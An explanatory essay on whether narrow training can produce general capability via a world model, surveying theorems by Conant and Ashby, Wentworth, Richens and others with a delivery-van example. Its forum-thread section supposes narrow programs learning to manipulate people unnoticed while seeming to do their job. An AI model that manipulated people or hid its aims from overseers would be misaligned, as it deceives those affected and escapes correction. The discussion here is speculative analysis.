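# How training on a narrow task can produce general capability through a world model

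## What is the claim, and what do "narrow", "general" and "world model" mean?

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems today learn from examples or practice, rather than following rules written out by a programmer. A developer picks a score, such as the number of chess games won or next words guessed correctly, and training adjusts the system until the score rises. Some people who write about AI suspect that the system may gain many abilities beyond the one the developer wanted, because it can often raise its score by learning how its surroundings work, and that knowledge is useful for other tasks. Training on a single task might therefore produce a broadly capable system, even if nobody set out to build one.

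The argument has four links:

1. Prediction. The task rewards a system for predicting what will happen, including what its own actions will bring about.
2. Model. Good prediction requires a model of whatever produces the outcomes.
3. Surplus. That model holds more than the task uses.
4. Transfer. The surplus becomes ability at other tasks.

Any link can hold while the next one fails, so the conclusion is less certain than any single link. If each of the four links has a 70% chance of holding when the earlier ones do, the conclusion has about a 24% chance. Each link can also hold only partly. A system might model a little of its world and apply a little of that to a neighbouring task. That would be interesting, but it would fall far short of general capability, which means competence at many kinds of task, including tasks the system never trained on.

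### What training does

A neural network is a program containing a very large number of adjustable numbers, which together determine its output for each input. Training repeatedly runs the program, measures its score and adjusts the numbers slightly in a direction that should improve the score. Nobody writes the knowledge in, and the adjustments depend only on the score, not on how the program achieves it. Both the argument and the objections to it rest on this fact, since training will keep a crude trick as readily as a piece of understanding if the trick scores as well.

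A hypothetical firm trains a program to route its delivery vans and scores it by minutes saved. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, which here means where the vans are, how full each road is, and which parcels remain. A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action from what it has observed. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) writes it as π(a | h, g), the probability of taking action a given the history h of observations and actions so far and the task g. The history matters because an agent usually sees only part of the state. For the delivery program, g never changes, whereas a *goal-conditioned agent* takes g as an input and can pursue different goals with the same policy.

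A *transition probability*, p(s′ | s, a), is the chance that action a in state s leads to next state s′. Suppose the bridge into town is clear at eight in the morning. If the program sends five vans over it, the chance of a jam is 10 per cent; if it sends thirty, the chance is 60 per cent. Crossing takes 8 minutes less than the ring road if the bridge stays clear and 20 minutes more if it jams. Five vans therefore save an average of 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 20 = 5.2 minutes each, while thirty lose an average of 8.8 minutes each. Old records, from days when few vans took the bridge, show only that the bridge is fast. A program that learned only this would send all thirty vans over it.

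### The delivery program, link by link

Because of the bridge, the program does better if it predicts its own effect on traffic. It also does better if it predicts which drivers will run late and which customers will be out. But prediction does not always help. A firm with three vans in a large city has no effect on traffic, so its program has no such effect to predict. And where traffic readings are updated every few seconds and a van can turn round with little delay, reacting may work as well as predicting.

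Suppose prediction does pay. The program may still manage it by memory. A table of average journey times by road, weekday and hour might capture most of the available gain and contain no account of why roads fill. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a cleaner example: one could write a program that predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves, and they think it unhelpful to credit such a program with a model of the game. Tables fail on new cases. When the bridge closes for repairs, last year's figures for the ring road are wrong, while a program that had captured how drivers choose between roads could still make a decent forecast. So the step from prediction to a model is most plausible where a task keeps producing situations that the training records do not contain. (Theorists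 have tried to prove a version of it for agents that pursue many goals.)

The program may also learn more than it needs to plan routes. A missed delivery wastes time, so it helps to predict the chance that somebody will open a given door at a given hour. The program might work this out from working patterns, school holidays and the age of the household, knowledge that would also be useful to an insurer. Or it might just store the probability itself. Training could favor either outcome. A compact model of how households live may take less memory than separate entries for ten thousand doors, but training doesn't reward the program for learning details that never change a route.

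Even with a rich model of customers, the program can output only routes. Its knowledge of who is at home could help a political party plan an election canvass, but the program has no way to receive that request. Someone would have to add new outputs or use *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an already trained model on a chosen task or dataset. If the converted program then did better than one built from scratch, that would be *transfer*, a change for better or worse in performance on one task caused by training on another. But canvassing is similar to parcel delivery. A program that could also plan refuse collection and school bus routes would handle many routing problems but be no closer to drafting a contract.

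### Narrow objective and narrow data

The word "narrow" covers two separate properties. A *narrow objective* is a single fixed score that training improves. *Narrow data* is training experience from one small domain. The delivery program has both, and so does a chess program that learns only from chess games.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, combine a narrow objective with very broad data. In the first stage of training they only guess the next word or fragment of a word, an objective as fixed as minutes saved. But the text comes from across the internet, and Zhu points out that it is full of events, actions and their consequences. Depending on the passage, the program learns to predict what a person will do next or what will follow from the act. The broad abilities of language models are good evidence that a narrow objective need not produce a narrow system. They are much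 weaker evidence about what a system can learn from narrow data such as van logs. Zhu also credits fine-tuning and practice with rewards, which come after the guessing stage, for these abilities.

How much the data matters is disputed. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, starts from the premise that the diversity of physical experience in the training data limits how well a system can generalise in the physical world, and that design and computing power affect only how efficiently it approaches that limit. If this is right, the delivery firm has little reason to worry that its system will become generally capable in the physical world, however long it trains on its own logs. But this is a premise of the paper, and "one small domain" can cover a lot. The logs of a firm that calls at every address in a country record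 a fair amount about how people live.

### What counts as a world model

For this argument, a *world model* is internal information from which a system, or someone inspecting it, can predict how the environment will change, including in response to actions. A *state representation* is weaker, because it is only an internal record of the environment's current state. For example, a wall map with a pin for every van is a state representation, since nobody could predict from the pins alone what would happen if thirty vans took the bridge.

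Researchers do not agree on this usage. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines the term much as above, by how an environment evolves and how that depends on an agent's actions. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines it mainly as predicting the next state from the current state and an action, but reports that different fields have diverged. A specialist in computer vision may judge a world model by how good its generated pictures look, and a specialist in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) by whether it improves performance on a task. Zhu counts as a world model any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. The Shanghai team finds no consensus, and separates researchers who want a model mainly to understand the present situation from those who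 want it to predict future states.

Li and colleagues deliberately use a definition that doesn't require prediction. They say a network has a world model if some simple function can read a simplified state of the world from the network's internal activity. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose controller keeps track of the robot's place on a floor plan. Researchers usually look for a world model of this kind with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a particular fact from the network's activity. The function has to be simple because a complex one could work out the state itself and reveal little about the network. Li and colleagues also require that no equally simple function can read the same fact from the raw input, since otherwise the network has learned nothing by representing it.

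One of their examples shows why the choice of words matters. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a network only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found that the activity of a single unit matched the best methods of the day at predicting whether a review was favourable. Li and colleagues treat that unit as a model of the reviewer's state of mind. On the stricter usage it is a very small state representation, which tracks how pleased the reviewer is but contains nothing about how a refund would change that. The result is still striking, because the network was not trained to track mood. But a paper that reports a "world model" may have found only a state representation like this one, while the argument requires knowledge of what actions lead to.

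It also matters whether the world model was designed into the agent or arose without anyone planning for it. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, designed it in. They first trained a large network to model the agent's surroundings, without reference to any task, and then trained a small controller to perform a task using that model. The worry about accidental generality concerns models that nobody planned. Zhu notes that learning a policy need not involve an explicit world model, though acting well often requires capturing relevant parts of the environment implicitly. Much of the dispute is about whether acting well always requires this.

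### Craik's model and Brooks's reply

The idea that a mind works by carrying a model of its surroundings is older than the digital computer. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) broke reasoning into three steps. A person translates outside events into symbols, derives other symbols from them, and translates the result back into events, as an engineer does when building to a design. This lets a person test a bridge mentally without sending a train over a real one. Craik thought that machines already did something similar. Kelvin's tide predictor uses pulleys on levers to combine oscillations so that its output rises and falls with the tide, though the device looks nothing like the sea. He thought an organism with a small-scale model "of external reality and of its own possible actions" could try out alternatives and react to situations before they arose.

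Craik claimed that such models are useful. He offered the idea that brains rely on them as a hypothesis, called the physiological evidence scanty, and allowed that a mind may not work only in this way. So he gives some support to the idea that prediction is useful and rather less to the idea that competence requires a model. His tide predictor is also a difficulty for the surplus link, because it is a working model of a real process but predicts only tides.

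Half a century later Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued against giving robots internal models. Early robots such as Shakey and the Cart sensed a room, built a two- or three-dimensional model of it, planned a path in the model and then moved. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) reports that they were extremely slow, even in surroundings arranged for them, and that perception and model-building took up much of their computing time. Brooks's own robot, Allen, had no such model and relied on repeated sensor readings instead. By his account, it outperformed the Cart on comparable tasks with much less computation. He concluded that "the world is its own best model" and that complete internal models were impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action.

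Readers have sometimes taken this view to be more extreme than it was. *Intelligence without Representation*, a later history of the debate, quotes Brooks as saying that critics often took an earlier paper of his to advocate no representation at all. His robots could hold internal state, but they had no central model of everything around them.

A dispatcher built on Brooks's principles would read the traffic and reroute the vans without ever forecasting. That is a serious proposal where observations arrive early enough to act on. It does poorly at the bridge, because when the thirty vans set out, no sensor can detect the jam they will cause. Brooks's reply is therefore strongest against the prediction link in tasks where feedback is quick and mistakes are easy to correct, and weakest where actions have delayed effects that nobody can undo. Brooks expected his approach to extend to all of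 intelligence, and he called this an empirical question.

### By mistake or on purpose

In an online forum thread about AI safety, one participant listed programs that might develop into artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the breadth of human ability, even though their makers were trying to build something else. The list included an improved voice assistant, a writer of text advertisements, a spam generator, a stock trader, a maker of viral music videos and a program that searches large amounts of data for threats to national security. The participant thought several of these would have formally specified goals that require some manipulation of people in the short term but that a program could satisfy without any people in the long term. A program that learned to manipulate its audience would not arouse suspicion, because it would seem to be doing its job. Gizmodo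 similarly suggested to a popular audience that recommendation engines and spam filters might develop into AGI, because both must learn how people behave.

The first objection in the thread was that if people know enough to make one of these programs generally intelligent by mistake, they know enough to do it on purpose, so AGI will most likely come from somebody trying to build it. The original participant asked in reply whether somebody would have used that knowledge to make money before anyone knew it was sufficient. Another contributor thought the stock trader had the most to gain from generality, because an investor has to tell a workable project from attractive nonsense, while an advertisement about nanotechnology only has to be interesting. The same contributor conceded that having an incentive is different from having solved the problem.

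The objection has held up well as a forecast of what comes first. At the time of the thread, a participant could dismiss the people attempting AGI as kooks, but Zhu now describes generalist agents as a long-standing goal of the field. Deliberate builders also have a reason to pay for broad data, which a delivery firm does not. But the objection assumes that anyone who can produce a result knows they can, and training weakens that assumption. A developer can know how to raise a program's score without knowing what the program will have learned by the time the score is high, and that is all "by mistake" has to mean.

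Brian Tomasik, in an undated essay on his website Reducing Suffering, doubts that the mistake would happen at a single moment. He expects narrow AI to turn into AGI "step by step". DeepMind's 2015 Atari player was more general than earlier programs built for one game, and OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 could do some rudimentary translation, summarising and question answering without training specific to those tasks, though both remained narrow in most other respects. His main reason is that intelligence, like an economy, seems to come from many interacting parts, so a breakthrough in one part improves the whole only a little. If one of a hundred equally important components grows by 10,000 per cent in a year and the others grow by 2 per cent, the new total is 0.01 × 101 + 0.99 × 1.02, or about double the original.

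Tomasik says that neither side has a conclusive argument and that he had not followed the literature closely. His sum also depends on the choice to add the components up. If the four links hold, a good world model would be an input to many of the other components, so improving it would raise them all together, and growth could be much more abrupt than his figures suggest. If he is right that growth is gradual, a developer would get many chances to notice a system broadening, but would have no obvious point at which to call it general. Lawmakers who have to define general-purpose AI face the same difficulty.

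## Must an agent that can pursue many goals have a world model?

Craik hypothesized that minds use internal models, and Brooks responded with robots that had no central model, but neither proved what a competent agent must contain. Without a proof, the step from good performance to a world model is only plausible. The first well-known attempt at a proof, from 1970, proved much less than its title suggests. Recent proofs do show that an agent must have a world model in the predictive sense, but only if it can pursue many goals, and the result depends partly on which goals the proofs use.

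### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who worked in cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator keeps an outcome steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Conant and Ashby claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates, and therefore that making a model is necessary. The paper has more than 1,700 citations.

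*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) explains the theorem using three variables: a disturbance S, the regulator's response R, and an outcome Z that depends only on S and R. The regulator observes S perfectly before it responds. A regulator is good if it makes the entropy of Z, a measure of how spread out the outcomes are, as low as possible and does not act randomly when randomness has no benefit.

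A good regulator always gives the same response to the same disturbance. Suppose instead that it sometimes gives one response and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. One of those outcomes is at least as common overall as the other. Always choosing the response that leads to that outcome would make the outcomes less spread out, so the regulator cannot have been optimal. In Harwood's example, there are three equally likely disturbances, and a regulator that chooses its response to one of them by coin toss gets its usual outcome five times in six, with an entropy of 0.65 bits. If it always chooses the response that leads to the usual outcome, the entropy falls to zero. If the two responses lead to the same outcome, choosing between them at random adds needless complexity, which a good regulator also avoids.

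The theorem establishes only this, which is much weaker than having a model. A regulator that gives the same response to everything also satisfies the theorem's condition, and in some settings such a regulator is optimal. Harwood thinks it makes no sense to call that a model of the system. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator could also copy its input to its output, however complicated the system, and still count as a model. The proof also lets the regulator see the system directly, so the regulator doesn't have to infer anything about it.

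Low entropy is also an odd standard of success, since a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F meets it. In the comments on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, one reader imagines a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that fought the garbage would sometimes fail, so outcomes would vary, whereas one that did nothing would get filthy streets every time and count as a good regulator. Another reader replied that Conant and Ashby had openly defined success as low entropy and never claimed that it meant a desirable result. That reply is fair, but it doesn't support their conclusion about models.

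Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, add that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They preserve the intuition in another form by showing that an observer can interpret any agent able to perform a regulation task in terms of a model. This gives limited support to the argument about general capability, because a model in an observer's interpretation may not be something the agent can apply to a second task.

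### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth changes the problem so that a regulator has a reason to keep a model. The regulator first receives data about the system and decides what to store. Later it learns which task it faces, and it must act on the stored information without looking at the original data again.

Suppose a dispatcher reads overnight road reports, can keep only a short note, and learns the day's deliveries in the morning. If the deliveries could be anywhere, the note has to preserve everything the reports reveal about every road. If the note must also be as short as possible, it has to leave out everything else, such as who wrote each report. The note then contains the best estimate of the state of the roads that the reports allow. Wentworth proves a general version, in which the stored information must match, apart from how it is encoded, the probabilities that a perfect reasoner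 would assign to each state of the system after seeing the data.

The result has four conditions. The regulator acts optimally. It receives information in more than one stage and has to keep some of it. It stores no more than it needs. The later information can select among many tasks, varied enough that any two different estimates of the system have different best strategies on at least one task. This last condition does the most to make a model necessary. With only a few fixed tasks, the regulator could store instructions instead, as a dispatcher who served the same three addresses every day could rely on a note to take the ring road.

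One commenter applied the result to neural networks, with the training examples as the early data, the network's adjustable numbers as the note, and new inputs as the later information. But trained networks are neither optimal nor as compact as possible. Another commenter, though enthusiastic about the theorem, conceded that real training data might not be varied enough to meet the fourth condition, and expected a network to store information about the aspects of the world that training had so far made relevant. This weaker claim is more plausible, but nobody in the thread proved it. Wentworth's "model" also need not be a world model as defined here. An estimate of how full the roads are this morning is a state representation, and would be a world model only if the unknown "system" included the rules by which roads fill up.

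### The theorem of Richens and colleagues

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) deals with those rules directly. It defines a world model as an approximation of an environment's transition probabilities with bounded error. It dismisses the 1970 theorem for much the same reasons as Wentworth does.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the state completely, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. The simplest goals are to reach one of a given set of states, or to take a given action, either now, at the next step or eventually. These can be combined as sub-goals in a fixed order, and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is the *goal depth*. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot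 might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

The agent is goal-conditioned and always acts the same way given the same goal and history. Its *failure rate* is how far its chance of achieving a goal falls short of the best possible chance, as a fraction of that best chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time and this one succeeds 60 per cent, its failure rate is 0.25. The theorem applies to any such agent whose failure rate is at most δ for every goal up to depth n. It makes no assumption about how the agent was trained or built, or about whether its preferences are rational.

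From the behaviour of such an agent alone, Richens and colleagues show how to compute an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an outcome follows an action half the time (P = 0.5) and goals have up to 101 steps in order, the error for a perfect agent (δ = 0) is at most √(0.5/100), or about 0.07. For an agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.5), the limit rises to 0.10. For one that succeeds a tenth as often (δ = 0.9), it is 0.22, but goals with ten times as many steps bring it back to 0.07. So even an agent that usually fails at very long tasks has to encode the environment quite accurately if it succeeds a tenth as often as the best possible agent.

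For rare events, the error bound can be larger than the probability itself. If P is 0.01, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 101 is about 0.014, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited horizons or some failures need only a sparse model that covers the more common transitions.

### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof turns the agent's goals into bets. In the delivery example, the bridge jams with probability 0.6 when thirty vans set out over it. Here the agent's goal is to send thirty vans over the clear bridge on 50 separate occasions. To succeed, it must either flash the depot lights first and then see at most k jams, or sound the horn first and then see more than k. Its first action commits it to one side of the bet. Each trial has two sub-goals, sending the vans and getting the stated result, so the 50 trials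 and the opening signal make a goal of depth 101.

If k is 29, "at most 29 jams" comes true about 44 per cent of the time, so a perfect agent sounds the horn. If k is 30, "at most 30 jams" comes true about 55 per cent of the time, so the agent flashes the lights. Anyone who watched only the opening signal for each value of k could see that the choice changes at 30 and divide by 50 to get the chance of a jam, 0.6, without visiting the bridge.

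The flip is a less exact guide to the probability when the agent is imperfect. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may take the worse side of a bet as long as that side is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. In the bridge example, the flip can therefore come anywhere from k = 29 to k = 32, which puts the estimate between 0.58 and 0.64. The theorem's general bound for this case, about 0.10 either way, is looser because it must hold for every probability and failure rate.

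Richens and colleagues give an algorithm that repeats the bets for each combination of state, action and next state until it has a model of the whole environment. It needs no access to the agent's internal workings, only the ability to set goals and see the first action. The result differs from older theorems such as Leonard Savage's, in which an agent that satisfies certain rules of rationality behaves as if it held some set of beliefs, though those beliefs could be wrong. One can fit beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts at random. Here the recovered probabilities are close to the true ones, because an agent with false ones would lose too many bets.

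### Agents that look one step ahead

At depth 1 the formula divides by zero and gives no useful limit. A second theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that this reflects a fact about such agents rather than a weakness of the proof. Even if an agent is optimal for every goal that must come true immediately after its first action, its choices place no limit on any single transition probability.

For example, if all actions in an environment have the same effect, every choice is optimal, whether the chance of a given next state is 1 per cent or 99 per cent. An observer who sees only the agent's choices therefore cannot rule out either figure. In more ordinary environments, the agent must pick the action most likely to succeed, but it never has to estimate how likely success is.

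So a short-sighted agent can do its task perfectly while encoding very little about its environment. From its choices, we can tell which action is at least as likely as any other to bring about each outcome, but not how likely that outcome is. This fits the earlier conclusion about where Brooks's approach works best. An agent needs a model when it has to weigh sequences of events whose probabilities multiply.

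### A test with 20 states and 5 actions

To test the method, Richens and colleagues randomly generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in a given state could lead to at most five next states. They trained agents on records of random exploration 500 to 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length. They then used a simplified algorithm to query the agents with goals of increasing depth.

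This algorithm uses simpler bets than the proof does. It gives the agent a choice between an unbroken run of successes and one of failures, and finds the lengths at which the agent switches. For the bridge, nine jams in a row and five clear crossings in a row each have a probability of about 1 per cent if the probability of a jam is 0.6. If the agent switches at those lengths, its choices therefore imply a jam probability near 0.6.

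More training and deeper goals both made the recovered model more accurate. With goals of depth 10, the mean error was 0.171 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.066 for agents with 10,000 steps. For the agents with 10,000 steps, the error fell to 0.034 at depth 50 and only slightly further, to 0.031, at depth 600. This levelling off suggests that most of the remaining error came from what the agents had learned, which deeper goals could not correct.

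Every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. Encouragingly, the estimates were still good, because average performance was high. However, the agents were model-based, meaning that each one learned transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them. The algorithm had no access to these internal models, so the experiment is a sound test of extraction, but it does not test whether an agent built without a model would come to have one.

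### From a few tasks to any task

As stated so far, the theorem shows that an agent has a world model if it can already pursue every goal up to some depth. Because it assumes this broad ability, it doesn't address the worry that training on a narrow task could accidentally produce it.

The proof by Richens and colleagues connects narrow training to general capability because it doesn't use the full range of goals. To recover one transition probability, it needs only a bet for each value of k, and they expect that many other small sets of tasks would also work. An agent with accurate transition probabilities has enough information to plan for any well-defined goal in the same environment, without further experience. So learning to perform some sets of simple tasks implies enough knowledge, in principle, for every task. Richens and colleagues think this could explain why large trained models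 show abilities that nobody trained them for. They also suggest that, in animals, simple navigation under threat of death might have selected for planning, imagination and social reasoning without any special pressure from social life. The suggestion about animals is speculation, since the theorem concerns small, fully visible environments and not evolution.

The test environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so 50 trials for each would mean about 100,000 bets, or fewer if the questioner searched efficiently for each flip. That is far fewer than the number of possible goals, but the bets cover every transition in the environment. An agent that had learned only the bets about the bridge would know only about the bridge. An agent that has learned separate facts about each road can combine them to plan a route that none of its training tasks asked for.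 This ability is limited to the environment the tasks covered, and even coping with changes to that environment takes further knowledge of cause and effect.

By the same reasoning, if an agent needs an accurate model to handle long and varied tasks, training the agent is at least as hard as learning the model. Richens and colleagues point out that the real world is open-ended and partly unpredictable, and conclude that agents can have guaranteed competence over long horizons only in domains where learning such a model is feasible. On this view, a delivery firm that trained a general agent would have to supply, knowingly or not, the experience needed to learn a model of much more than deliveries.

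### Do the goals just ask for the answer?

The goals in the proof are odd. Few people want exactly "at most 29 jams in 50 attempts", and an agent that can choose correctly between that and the alternative has more or less answered a question about the probability, so it may seem unremarkable that one can extract the answer. Cifuentes (2026), who extends the theorem in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, makes a related observation about his own version of the proof. He notes that the goals are independent of the world apart from the one probability in question, and that the agent reasons only at the first step, when it works out which side of the bet is more likely.

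I think this objection weakens the theorem's reach more than its truth.

Ordinary planning does contain implicit bets. The bridge saves each van 8 minutes if clear and adds 20 if jammed, so it is worth taking whenever the chance of a jam is below 8/28, or about 29 per cent. A dispatcher that faced many different stakes would switch roads at many different thresholds, and its switches would reveal the probability much as the artificial bets do. If the stakes never changed, its choice would show only whether the chance of a jam was above or below 29 per cent. So the theorem's conclusion carries over to everyday goals to the extent that their stakes vary. Nobody has yet measured how much the stakes vary in any realistic collection of tasks.

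Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a world model, but they acknowledge that this does not show the agent uses the model to plan. Their algorithm could extract accurate transition probabilities from an enormous table that lists the right first action for every goal, although no part of the table computes a prediction. The table meets the definition of a world model used here, which allows someone inspecting the system to do the predicting. But it helps much less with transfer, because to get a new ability from it, someone would have to run the extraction and give the result to a separate planner.

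The method can also underestimate what an agent knows. An agent that has learned a good model might still act badly because it plans badly. Probes, which read a network's internal activity, could still detect the model in such a case.

### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes removes two of the original assumptions, that the agent never acts at random and that it sees the whole state. He proves that the theorem still holds for agents that act at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half, even though randomised methods in computing often solve a problem with less understanding than fixed ones. The threshold is one half because an agent that tosses a coin over every bet wins at least half as often as the best agent, and an observer learns nothing from its choices. Below that rate, an observer can look for the k at which the agent starts to favour the other side. The guarantee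 is looser than the original, with an error limit of about 0.11 instead of 0.07 for P = 0.5, 50 trials and a perfect agent.

Strangely, the extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, making it effectively blind. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to the true states and carry no penalty for delay. A blind agent can wander at random until it happens to have made all the attempts, and may achieve the goal without ever finding out. It only has to get the opening bet right. He notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, a blind agent could be optimal and know nothing of the underlying world, and that a penalty for delay might make the result false. So this part of the extension depends heavily on how the goals are worded.

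His third result reduces the number of goals. The original bets combine a huge number of alternatives, because "at most 29 jams" covers every order in which the jams could fall. Cifuentes needs only two alternatives per goal, a run of successes or a run of failures, as in the earlier experiment. For agents that do not act at random and have a failure rate below one half, the error shrinks roughly as log n/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original guarantee. In practice, though, long runs are very unlikely, so the agent has to choose well between two options that both almost always fail, and training by trial and error would seldom reward it for doing so.

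### Average performance and memory

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, drops the demand that the agent do well on every goal and asks only for good average performance. He also allows random choices. His central step is a formula for a single bet. If the likelier side wins with probability ½ + m, and the agent puts a share w of its choices on the wrong side, its failure rate is

δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

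For an event with a probability of 0.8, m is 0.3 and the fraction is 0.75. An agent with a failure rate of 0.15 on this bet therefore chooses wrongly 20 per cent of the time. For an event with a probability of 0.52, the fraction is only 0.08, so an agent could choose wrongly every time without its failure rate reaching 0.15. Good performance therefore requires an agent to usually choose correctly when one outcome is much more likely than the other, but not when the two are almost equally likely.

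When the agent sees the whole state, Nayebi recovers approximate transition probabilities from average performance over the same kind of graded bets that Richens and colleagues used. When part of the state is hidden, he proves that even-money bets are not enough, because two environments with different probabilities can have the same best choice on every such bet. To recover the actual probabilities, he has the agent compare each event with several lotteries that have different known chances of winning. With a perfect agent, ten evenly spaced lotteries give a typical error of at most 0.05, whereas one lottery allows an error of 0.5, which is useless. This supports the concern about the goals, since the precision of the recovered model comes from the precision of the questions. Nayebi also writes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test.

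His result about memory does not require such fine questioning. Suppose the traffic readings are the same on two mornings, but on one of them thirty vans left the depot five minutes ago. A jam is 80 per cent likely on that morning and 20 per cent on the other. If the agent's memory does not distinguish the two mornings, it must place the same bet on both, and its average failure rate over the pair is 0.375 however it bets. An agent that does better must remember something about the vans.

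*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that has to work in several versions of an environment without being told which one it is in. Suppose a van should turn left at a certain junction on school days and right in the holidays, but the junction looks the same in both cases. The paper proves that an agent that performs nearly as well as possible in both versions must reach the junction with different memory contents in each.

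The size of the required difference depends on how many points a mistake loses. Suppose the agent is sure to pass through the junction, a wrong turn there loses 10 points, and the delay in reaching it reduces later points to 90 per cent of their value. Then any agent that scores less than 4.5 points below the best possible in both versions must remember something that distinguishes them. If the shortfall is only 0.9 points, the two distributions of memory contents must differ by at least 0.8, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

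This result is firm, but it requires the agent to remember very little. One remembered bit, school day or holiday, would satisfy it, and that bit represents the state without describing how traffic moves. Yamin and colleagues say that the separation does not let anyone reconstruct the transition probabilities from memory. To get closer to that, they also assume a family of test goals whose values equal one-step predictions, and a memory rich enough to estimate the value of every action for each of those goals. Under these two assumptions, the local dynamics can be approximately decoded from memory. The agent then has a world model because its memory must already contain the information needed to predict what each action would lead to, while an agent whose goals require only the correct turn at the junction can manage with the single bit.

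## How much of the world must a system model for one task?

An agent that can pursue many goals reveals its environment's transition probabilities through its choices. A delivery program that only tries to save time makes fewer kinds of choices, and the theorems about many goals do not cover it. For one simple setting, we now know exactly how much of the world a system must model, and the amount is small. Real tasks give a learner reasons to learn more than that, though not always much more.

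### The least that an optimal policy can encode

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, imagine an observer who knows only that an environment has n states and m actions, and who treats every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. The observer then learns which policy is best for a given reward function, a rule that awards points for being in each state. Harwood and colleagues prove that this gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, where each bit halves the range of possibilities. The amount is the same for every reward function, except one that gives all states equal points. It also stays the same whether the agent maximises its total points over several steps, a total that counts later points for less, or its long-run average.

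The proof works by counting policies. A policy lists one action for each state, so with m actions and n states there are mⁿ policies. For example, if a van is either on time or late, and its driver can take the bridge or the ring road, there are four policies. In any world where the best policy is to take the bridge when on time and the ring road when late, we can swap the consequences of the two routes for a late van, so that the bridge leads to whatever the ring road used to lead to. A driver who always takes the bridge in this altered world meets the same events with the same probabilities as a driver following the original best policy did before the swap, so always taking the bridge is now the best policy.

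Each world where one policy is best therefore has a partner where the other is best, so the two policies are best in equal shares of worlds. The same holds for any two policies, so each of the four is best in a quarter of all worlds. Ties don't affect these shares, because two policies perform equally well only when the probabilities happen to match, and such worlds make up a zero share. Learning which policy is best rules out three-quarters of the possible worlds, which gives two bits of information about the world.

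The test environment that Richens and colleagues used has 20 states and 5 actions, which allows about 95 trillion policies. Knowing which one is best gives 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits, of information. The full dynamics contain 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free probabilities, since each action in each state has 20 possible results and the last probability follows from the other 19. That makes 46 bits about a fortieth of a bit per probability, while learning only whether one probability is above or below its median takes one bit.

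Such a policy is a list of 20 choices among five options, so it can hold at most about 46 bits. The theorem shows that in almost every world all of this capacity is used, because a wrong entry anywhere in the list loses points. The limit also means that recovering a whole model takes many goals. To get even one bit for each of the 1,900 probabilities, an observer would need the best policies for at least 41 different reward functions.

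One goal therefore determines only a small part of the model. An agent that has only the list of best actions knows that action 3 is best in state 7, but it cannot work out what to do instead if the points change. A system can perform its one task perfectly without the surplus knowledge that the argument for accidental generality relies on.

But the theorem gives a minimum, and a learner may hold more. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form the information takes inside an agent. To fill in the list, a learner has to find out which actions are best, and it may keep some of what it discovers. It doesn't have to keep much. A common method stores only an estimate of the long-run points that follow each action in each state, which takes 100 numbers here, none of them a transition probability.

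The result also covers only optimal policies that have no memory, never act at random and see the whole state. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much an observer could learn from a policy that is good but not optimal. Points can depend only on states, so deducting points for fuel would break the proof, because swapping where two routes lead does not swap how much fuel they use. The proof also assumes that the observer's initial beliefs treat all actions alike. Someone who already knows roughly what bridges and ring roads do would learn less from watching the driver.

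### What makes one task demand more

Most real tasks have more than 20 states. If a dispatcher watches 30 roads, each of them clear or jammed, there are more than a billion possible situations. A table could list the best route for each, but training would never reach most of its entries. A program could instead store how long each road takes when clear and when jammed, which is only 60 numbers, and calculate the quickest route each morning.

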